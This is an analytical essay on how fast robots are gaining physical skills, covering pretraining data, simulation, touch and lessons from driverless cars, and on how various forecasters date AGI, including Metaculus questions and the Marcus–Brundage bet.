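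The formula also predicts a robot's average movement error, while a customer cares whether the robot completes the task. A robot with a small average error can still knock over a glass with one bad movement. Generalist AI therefore also tested real robots, with evaluators who didn't know which model they were watching. More pretraining again led to more successes.

In April 2026 the company released GEN-1, which it had trained on over half a million hours of recordings, up from 270,000 for GEN-0. These are the success rates that Generalist AI reports:

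| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

On average, failures fell from 36% to 1% in five months. More data can't be the only reason, because GEN-1 also had better algorithms and learned from its own practice. It needed about an hour of robot data for each task, and it didn't reach 99% success on some other tasks the company tried. This is strong evidence of progress on tasks chosen in advance, which is what a factory needs, but Wang's test is about tasks nobody has prepared for.

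Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) comes closer. A person demonstrates a task once, for 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot then tries it without further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar and taking money out of a wallet. With five minutes of demonstrations and brief training, it succeeded 83% of the time.

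The model also showed some flexibility. After learning to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, it could sweep with a banana instead, and when given a dustpan, it used it to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. This is some evidence against the complaint that robots fail as soon as the objects change. But an owner would still have to demonstrate each task, and clearing a dinner table takes dozens of such short actions.

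All these results come from Generalist AI, which chose the tasks and sells the models. An independent trial in homes that the company had never visited would be much better evidence.

### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known argument that progress will be slow is that robots have too little training data. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, uses an estimate that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train large vision-language models. Robots need recordings that combine video with the robot's movements, and the largest such collection he knew of in 2025 covered about one year. He concludes that, at that rate, collecting as much training data for a robot as ChatGPT had would take 100,000 years.

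The calculation assumes that nobody will collect data faster, so it measures the gap but doesn't predict how long the gap will last. A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours, and the table shows how long different collectors would need to record that much.

| Collector | Hours recorded per year | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist AI, at its late-2025 rate of 10,000 hours a week | 520,000 | About 1,700 years |
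| 10,000 robots, each recording 5,000 hours a year | 50 million | 17.5 years |
| 100,000 robots, each recording 5,000 hours a year | 500 million | 1.75 years |

A fleet of 100,000 robots is conceivable. IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, and a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone, according to Reuters. Running such a fleet would be harder, because 5,000 hours a year per robot is almost 14 hours a day, every day. If people controlled the robots remotely and each person worked 2,000 hours a year, the fleet would need 250,000 operators.

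Collecting data directly from people is cheaper. GEN-1 was pretrained only on recordings from devices that people wore or held while they worked, with no robot data. ACE Robotics is fitting sensors to workers on production lines and hopes to have tens of millions of hours of data within two years. Even 50 million hours would close only about 6% of Goldberg's gap, but it would be 100 times the half million hours used to train GEN-1.

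Hours of data are also a poor measure of how much a robot can learn. If a robot folds the same towel 10,000 times, the last thousand folds probably teach it very little. Generalist AI found that the quality and variety of its data mattered more than the volume. Goldberg points out that factories already have thousands of robots working around the clock, but most of them repeat one weld or spray one part, so saving their data would add little variety. A fleet of 100,000 robots could therefore record enough hours to close the gap in under two years and still learn nothing about tasks it hadn't practiced, such as tying shoelaces.

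On the other hand, robots may not need 877 million hours of data. In Generalist AI's formula, each tenfold increase in data reduces error by the same percentage, so that figure isn't a threshold. A robot model can also start from a vision-language model that already recognises cups and towels, so it doesn't have to learn everything from robot data.

Goldberg doesn't expect the wait to be 100,000 years either. He thinks companies should combine AI with traditional engineering to build robots that are useful now, then use the data from their work to teach them related skills. His company, Ambi Robotics, collected 22 years' worth of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages, and used it to help its machines learn to stack packages too. The machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person has to step in. Goldberg's approach is a plausible way to make steady progress,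 but robots would have to learn many related skills to get from sorting packages to doing household chores.

### Can video and simulation fill the gap?

There is enough video. Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone has about 35,000 years of it, a third of the data gap he describes. Xia and Wong report that the robotics company Rhoda trains its system on hundreds of millions of hours of web video.

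But a video of someone opening a jar doesn't record how hard they squeezed or exactly where their fingers were in three dimensions. Goldberg doesn't expect computer vision to recover those movements accurately from ordinary video in the foreseeable future.

But robots can benefit from video without recovering every movement. Xia and Wong describe research, presented by Chelsea Finn in 2026, in which adding video of people nearly doubled a robot's success rate in situations it had never directly observed. This worked only when the robot data were already varied. Video therefore seems able to make good robot data more useful, which would narrow the gap without removing the need for robots.

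Simulation has worked well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips. Goldberg says it is "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects, because a difference of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

GEN-1.5 suggests a way around part of this problem. Its developers recorded a demonstration in a simulator and showed it to the model, which then did the task with a real robot, although its pretraining included no simulated data. The simulator only had to show what the task was, because the model had already learned about real contact from real recordings. If this works more widely, companies could make demonstrations cheaply in software, but they would still need a lot of real data.

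### Touch and robot hands

Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the problem is the kind of data as well as the amount. He describes an experiment in Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled several matches and took about four times as long, although she could still see the matches and feel forces in the rest of her hand.

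A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, which lets a person tighten their grip before dropping it. Robot hands have nothing close to this. A person controlling a robot remotely gets little or no sense of touch, so recordings of the work leave out much of what a skilled hand responds to.

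Brooks argues from history that training robots on video of human hands will not make them dexterous. Machine learning transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but each time engineers already had good ways to turn the raw signal into useful data. Telephone engineers, for example, had spent decades finding out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

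The match experiment also supports a more optimistic conclusion, because the woman eventually lit the match. If losing fingertip touch slows a task but doesn't prevent it, a robot with cameras and crude force sensors could still be useful, especially if it costs less than a worker and can run all night. GEN-1 lacks a human sense of touch, but its developers say it packs a phone into its case in 15.5 seconds.

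Brooks' prediction for 2036 could therefore be right and still matter less than it seems, because robot hands may remain pathetic compared with human ones and still be good enough to handle boxes, laundry and dishes. He also says the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. That claim is easier to disprove, since a few factories using such robots profitably before then would be enough.

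Hardware will still slow progress. Brooks says nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work, which is why most robots still use a type of two-fingered gripper from the 1960s. Full-size walking robots are also dangerous when they fall. Doubling a robot's size in every direction makes it about eight times as heavy, and its legs need at least eight times as much energy. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size robot when it is walking. He expects many future "humanoids" to have wheels, which avoid most of this danger but don't help with stairs.

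### Help from general models and automated research

Wang's newest argument for rapid progress is that companies such as OpenAI will solve much of the problem for robot makers. The Stanford trial, in which GPT-6 Astra directed a Unitree robot to clean an unfamiliar kitchen, partly supports this. If a model can identify what a dishwasher is for and plan a route to it, the robot maker doesn't have to teach the robot those things.

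General knowledge helps less with the final movement. According to China Science Daily, Wang's explanation is that a language model receives and produces exact symbols, but a robot adds a small error each time it looks and moves. These errors can add up to a miss of a few millimetres or centimetres. GPT-7 might correct them if it reacts quickly and receives good data from the robot's sensors. Better scores in mathematics or computer use would be weak evidence that it can.

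AI can also speed up the research itself, which is the aim of Unitree's system of AI agents that write and test control code. Wang expects the system to improve whenever the underlying AI models do. Feng reports that people still have to check the robots' motion and how well they do the tasks.

How much AI speeds up a robotics project depends on how much of the project's time goes to physical trials. Suppose trials take half the time and AI does everything else ten times as fast. The project then takes 55% of the original time (0.5 + 0.5/10), which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Even if everything else took no time at all, the project would be only twice as fast.

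Measuring a robot's reliability takes more attempts as the robot improves, because failures become rarer. By a common rule of thumb, a robot that makes no mistakes in n attempts probably has a true failure rate below 3/n. Generalist AI's video of a robot folding 86 T-shirts in a row is therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 3.5%. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts would take about 3,000 attempts without a mistake. Those attempts would take ten hours if the robot folds a box in 12 seconds, but 250 hours if it clears a table in five minutes.

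Companies can run these trials on many robots at once, and 25 robots would finish the 250 hours in a long working day. So physical testing doesn't have to take years if a company can afford the robots and the people to reset the tables. Wear is harder to test, because running 700 fingers for a day doesn't show whether one finger will last two years.

### What happened to the predictions about driverless cars?

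Optimists about driverless cars were wrong for a long time. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla started its robotaxi service in 2025, with an employee in each car, and had 1,507 driverless vehicles registered in Texas by mid-November 2026.

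Brooks published dated predictions in January 2018 because he thought the hype had got out of hand. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, he recalls that people feared truck-driving jobs were about to disappear.

But anyone who had concluded from the missed deadlines that self-driving cars didn't work would also have been wrong. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* (2024) suggested that sceptics might feel vindicated, because authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets after traffic jams, blocked emergency vehicles and injuries. Four months later, Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, and it now gives more than 500,000.

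The meaning of "self-driving" also changed. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks says that in 2018 it meant a car that needed no human control beyond being told where to go. It now includes cars that remote staff monitor and occasionally help. He expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether the business is profitable. Forecasts about robots could come true in a similarly weaker sense, for example if a "household robot" calls a remote operator whenever it gets stuck.

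Driverless cars took more than a decade to get from impressive demonstrations to regular work without a driver, because rare situations kept causing failures. Robots face the same problem in homes, which are full of rare situations, and they must also handle physical contact, which cars avoid. Robot makers also have less data to draw on. Car companies could record useful data from millions of cars that people were already driving, but there aren't millions of general-purpose robots doing chores.

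In other respects, robots may have an easier time. A car has to be extremely safe before it can carry passengers without a driver, but a robot that drops one sock in 100 does little harm. Robot makers can start with harmless jobs and leave riskier ones, such as those involving babies or boiling water, until later. They also have large pretrained models, which didn't exist when Brin and Musk made their predictions. The history of self-driving cars isn't enough evidence to determine whether robots will need five years or fifteen. But it does suggest that a dependable product will arrive several years after any date a company gives for a breakthrough.

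### Three different speeds

Perception will probably advance fastest. Developers can test a new model on thousands of questions about rooms overnight, and companies have commercial reasons besides robotics to improve vision. Scores on some spatial tests have already risen quickly, though partly because models used shortcuts. Models seem more likely than not to match people on questions about directions by the end of 2028.

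Some kinds of physical prediction will probably be easy for AI systems and others hard. Wenhui Bao's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局* (2026) reports that Danijar Hafner, who led the work on Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, says the method for building useful world models now exists and needs data, computing power and refinement. Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft*, a task that involves thousands of actions, by practising inside its own predictions of the game. But *Minecraft* doesn't simulate wet plates or soft fingers. Predicting where a ball will roll needs only video, while predicting whether a plate will slip also depends on friction and force, which video doesn't record. The forecast about unfamiliar objects could easily come true later than 2028.

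Robots' physical skills will probably advance quickly in warehouses and slowly in homes. In a warehouse, a company can choose the boxes, fix the lighting, collect an hour of data for each task and keep someone nearby to help. Wang's test allows none of this. It also requires 80% without demonstrations, while GEN-1.5 scored only 59% on short tasks with a demonstration of each. Given the pace since 2025, a robot could pass the test by the end of 2028, but it seems more likely that none will.

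## When do forecasters expect AGI, and how much depends on robots?

Most forecasters who give a date for AGI count only mental or computer-based work, so robots could fail Wang Xingxing's test for years without affecting their forecasts. Even so, the dates range from 2027 to 2050.

### What each forecaster counts as AGI

Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* (2026). The company's leader, Demis Hassabis, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he suggested about 2030, possibly sooner, and Tom's Guide reports that he now expects it in 2028 or 2029. He admits that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason to be cautious about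 the exact years.

His colleague Shane Legg sets a lower bar. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he defines minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He would test an agent on all such tasks, then give teams of people full access to the system and months to search for weak points. Full AGI would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

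In September 2026 Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, and kept his forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. After the Riemann proof he raised this to 65%, according to Inc. Russia (2026), which does not quote him directly. This multiplies the odds by about 1.9 (65/35), a modest change for such a famous result, but minimal AGI depends on ordinary achievements rather than exceptional ones like the proof.

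The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, avoids the word "AGI" in its main forecasts. It uses these milestones instead:

- **Automated Coder:** a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.
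- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI can automate all white-collar work.

None of these requires a robot, though the last may require some understanding of space. A reader commenting on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) asked whether it includes visual-spatial ability, which white-collar workers such as architects need.

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains that this means a system more skilled than the most capable humans, able to work alone for weeks and to run as millions of copies. Anthropic acknowledges that how slowly the physical world responds might limit such a system.

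The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts about a demanding kind of AGI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with strong records on earlier forecasts). Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

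In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for the research group AI Impacts. They asked the broadest question, which was when unaided machines would be able to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Forecaster | What must arrive | Physical skill required? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
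| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | No | Early 2027 |
| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | Superhuman AI Researcher | No | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | No | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | No | 50% by 2028, reportedly now 65% |
| Hassabis | Human-level cognitive abilities | No | 2028 or 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | 2050, if before 2100 |
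| AI Impacts' researchers (2023) | Every task, better and more cheaply | Yes | 50% by 2047 |

The two latest dates suggest that including robots doesn't explain why some forecasts are later than others. AI Impacts' researchers included physical work and still gave an earlier date than the Institute's experts, who left it out. The surveys covered different groups in different years, so this doesn't show that physical work is easy for AI, but who answers and how demanding the definition of AGI is evidently matter a great deal.

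Forecasts depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues also asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation fully, and the 50% date was 2116. That is 69 years later than the 50% date for machines that can do every task, though it should be no later, because a machine that can do every task can do every occupation.

### Metaculus's weak and strong questions

Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of its users, has one question with a robot in it and one without. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) concerns a single system that can do four things:

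- pass a text-based Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize
- score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The "first general AI system" has to meet a different list:

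- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, when equipped with suitable robotic hardware
- score at least 75% in every subject of a broad knowledge test, and 90% on average
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt

Both questions require a "unified" system. In the copy of the rules hosted by Mantic, this means a system integrated enough to explain its answers or report its progress while it builds the model car, rather than a bundle of specialised programs. A demonstration, a confident and credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote of a special panel would settle the general question.

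In July 2026 the median forecast dates were 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general system. The second question requires robotics and also a much harder Turing test, so robotics may not account for the whole gap of just over four years.

Adding requirements also delays the forecast date, even if each new requirement is expected no later than the existing ones. Suppose forecasters gave the harder Turing test and the model car each a 50% chance by 2030, and thought the two were unrelated. The chance of having both by 2030 would be 25%, so the median date for the pair would fall after 2030.

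The weak question also limits how many SAT exams can be in a model's training data, which could delay its resolution. Developers train leading models on huge amounts of web text that probably contains more than ten SAT exams, so someone may have to train a special model to satisfy the rules. If Metaculus dropped the limit, the weak date might move earlier and the gap would widen, even if nobody changed their opinion of robots.

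The gap between Metaculus's median dates for weak and general AGI has shrunk, for reasons that seem to have little to do with robots. In February 2025 the medians were 21 October 2027 for weak AGI and 31 July 2032 for general AGI, more than four years and nine months apart. The general date has hardly moved since (a copy kept by Longterm Wiki shows September 2032 in March 2026), while the weak date has moved ten months later.

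The robot task is also easier than it sounds, because one success is enough. If assembling the car took 200 steps and a robot got each right 99% of the time, it would finish about 13% of its attempts, or about one in eight. A robot could therefore meet Metaculus's requirement by assembling a model Ferrari well before any robot passes Wang's test in unfamiliar homes.

Metaculus could isolate the effect of robotics by asking the same people the general question twice, with and without the requirement that a robot build the car. Asking "If a robot builds the car by 2028, when will AGI arrive?" wouldn't work as well, because forecasters who learned that a robot had built the car early would probably also conclude that AI in general was advancing fast, so their answers would mix the two effects. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes such conditional forecasts from causal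 ones.

### What "2050, if before 2100" means

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median date of 2050 assumes that this happens.

Imagine 100 possible futures. AGI arrives before 2100 in 80 of them, and in half of those, or 40, it arrives by 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, not 50%. The overall median is the year by which AGI has arrived in 50 of the 100 futures. That is 62.5% of the 80, so the year must be later than 2050. (This treats the panel as one forecaster. In reality the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians, and different experts may have supplied them.)

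A headline that experts "expect AGI in 2050" therefore makes them sound more confident than they are.

### How the AI Futures Project came back to 2027

*AI 2027* described AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the AI Futures Project's previous model. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo then moved his median for an Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, made only small changes.

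The largest change in forecasts came on 10 November, ten days before the Riemann announcement. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that they all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

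Their main reason was a report METR wrote after 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. METR also thought that hiring or a single research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

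This relies heavily on a single uncertain estimate. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, so a year of work might produce anywhere from 16 months to three years of progress. The estimate covers tasks that are easy to measure, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such forecasts overstate what AI can do in messy, real work. He writes that the length of tasks OpenAI's models could complete inside the company with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend implied. His data come mostly from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic hasn't published anything as detailed. METR could therefore be right about measurable progress at Anthropic while Naam is right about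 ordinary research tasks elsewhere.

Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He also complains that the forecasters should have made a large part of this change months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. Lifland's median moved three years within one autumn, which suggests that neither his old date nor his new one is very stable.

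### A bet on ten tasks

In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet that does not depend on how "AGI" is defined. Under the terms set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The loser gives money to a charity of the winner's choice, $20,000 if Brundage loses and $2,000 if Marcus does.

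They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. A panel of judges will decide what is technically feasible at a modest cost, defined as about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

The table gives a rough assessment of the tasks in late 2026, before any ruling by the judges.

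| Task | Prospects |
|---|---|
| Convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Nearly settled |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Nearly settled |
| Follow a new film, including when to laugh | Plausible |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond its literal text | Plausible |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Plausible |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Plausible |
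| Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventions | Doubtful |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Disputed |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Unlikely soon |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Unlikely soon |

Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis is good evidence for the first task. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But this is only one proof, and the clarified terms require success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. For video games, the ARC-AGI-3 results are encouraging, though many commercial games move much faster than ARC's puzzles.

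The same proof might satisfy the discovery task, since few results in mathematics are more important. However, Levent Alpöge chose the approach, so it is hard to say that the proof was found with "little or no human involvement". The judges would also have to decide whether mathematics counts as science for this task.

Writing is Brundage's biggest problem. Mowshowitz thinks AI is still "remarkably bad" at it. That is one critic's taste, but prizes also depend on taste. If AI fails at both the books and the screenplays, Brundage needs it to succeed at all eight of the other tasks. If each had an independent 90% chance, he would get all eight only 43% of the time. The real chance could be higher because a better model would help with all of them. But ten-to-one odds make sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91% confident of winning, and that now looks too high. In January 2025, 54 forecasters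 on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

Brundage could lose the bet even if AGI exists. He and Marcus say that four of the tasks push the limits of the most proficient humans, so a system could match ordinary people at everything and still fail too many tasks for him to win.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Some optimistic forecasts for 2025 did not come true. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and none did.

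*AI 2027* was more accurate, but it still predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions in *AI 2027* were on schedule.

Metaculus's date for weakly general AI has also moved later. The median was April 2027 in August 2025, October 2027 two months later, and August 2028 by July 2026, so it moved back 16 months in 11 months. Some delay is normal, because each month without the event rules out the earliest dates. But that doesn't explain why the median moved by more than the time that passed, so forecasters must also have become more doubtful, either about AI or about anyone meeting the question's odd conditions.

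Sceptics have made equally large mistakes, especially about mathematics. The New Indian Express reports in *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* that in October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao did not expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky notes, in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that a week before the proof forecasters expected one in 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

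Experts have also moved their dates earlier. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The systems released in that year can hardly have shortened the remaining work by 13 years, so much of the change must have been a correction of earlier pessimism.

Sceptics have been most wrong about problems whose answers a computer can check, where AI has improved fastest. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Forecasters who were too pessimistic about AI's progress on the Riemann hypothesis could therefore still be right about AGI, particularly if AGI is defined to require reliable work in every occupation.
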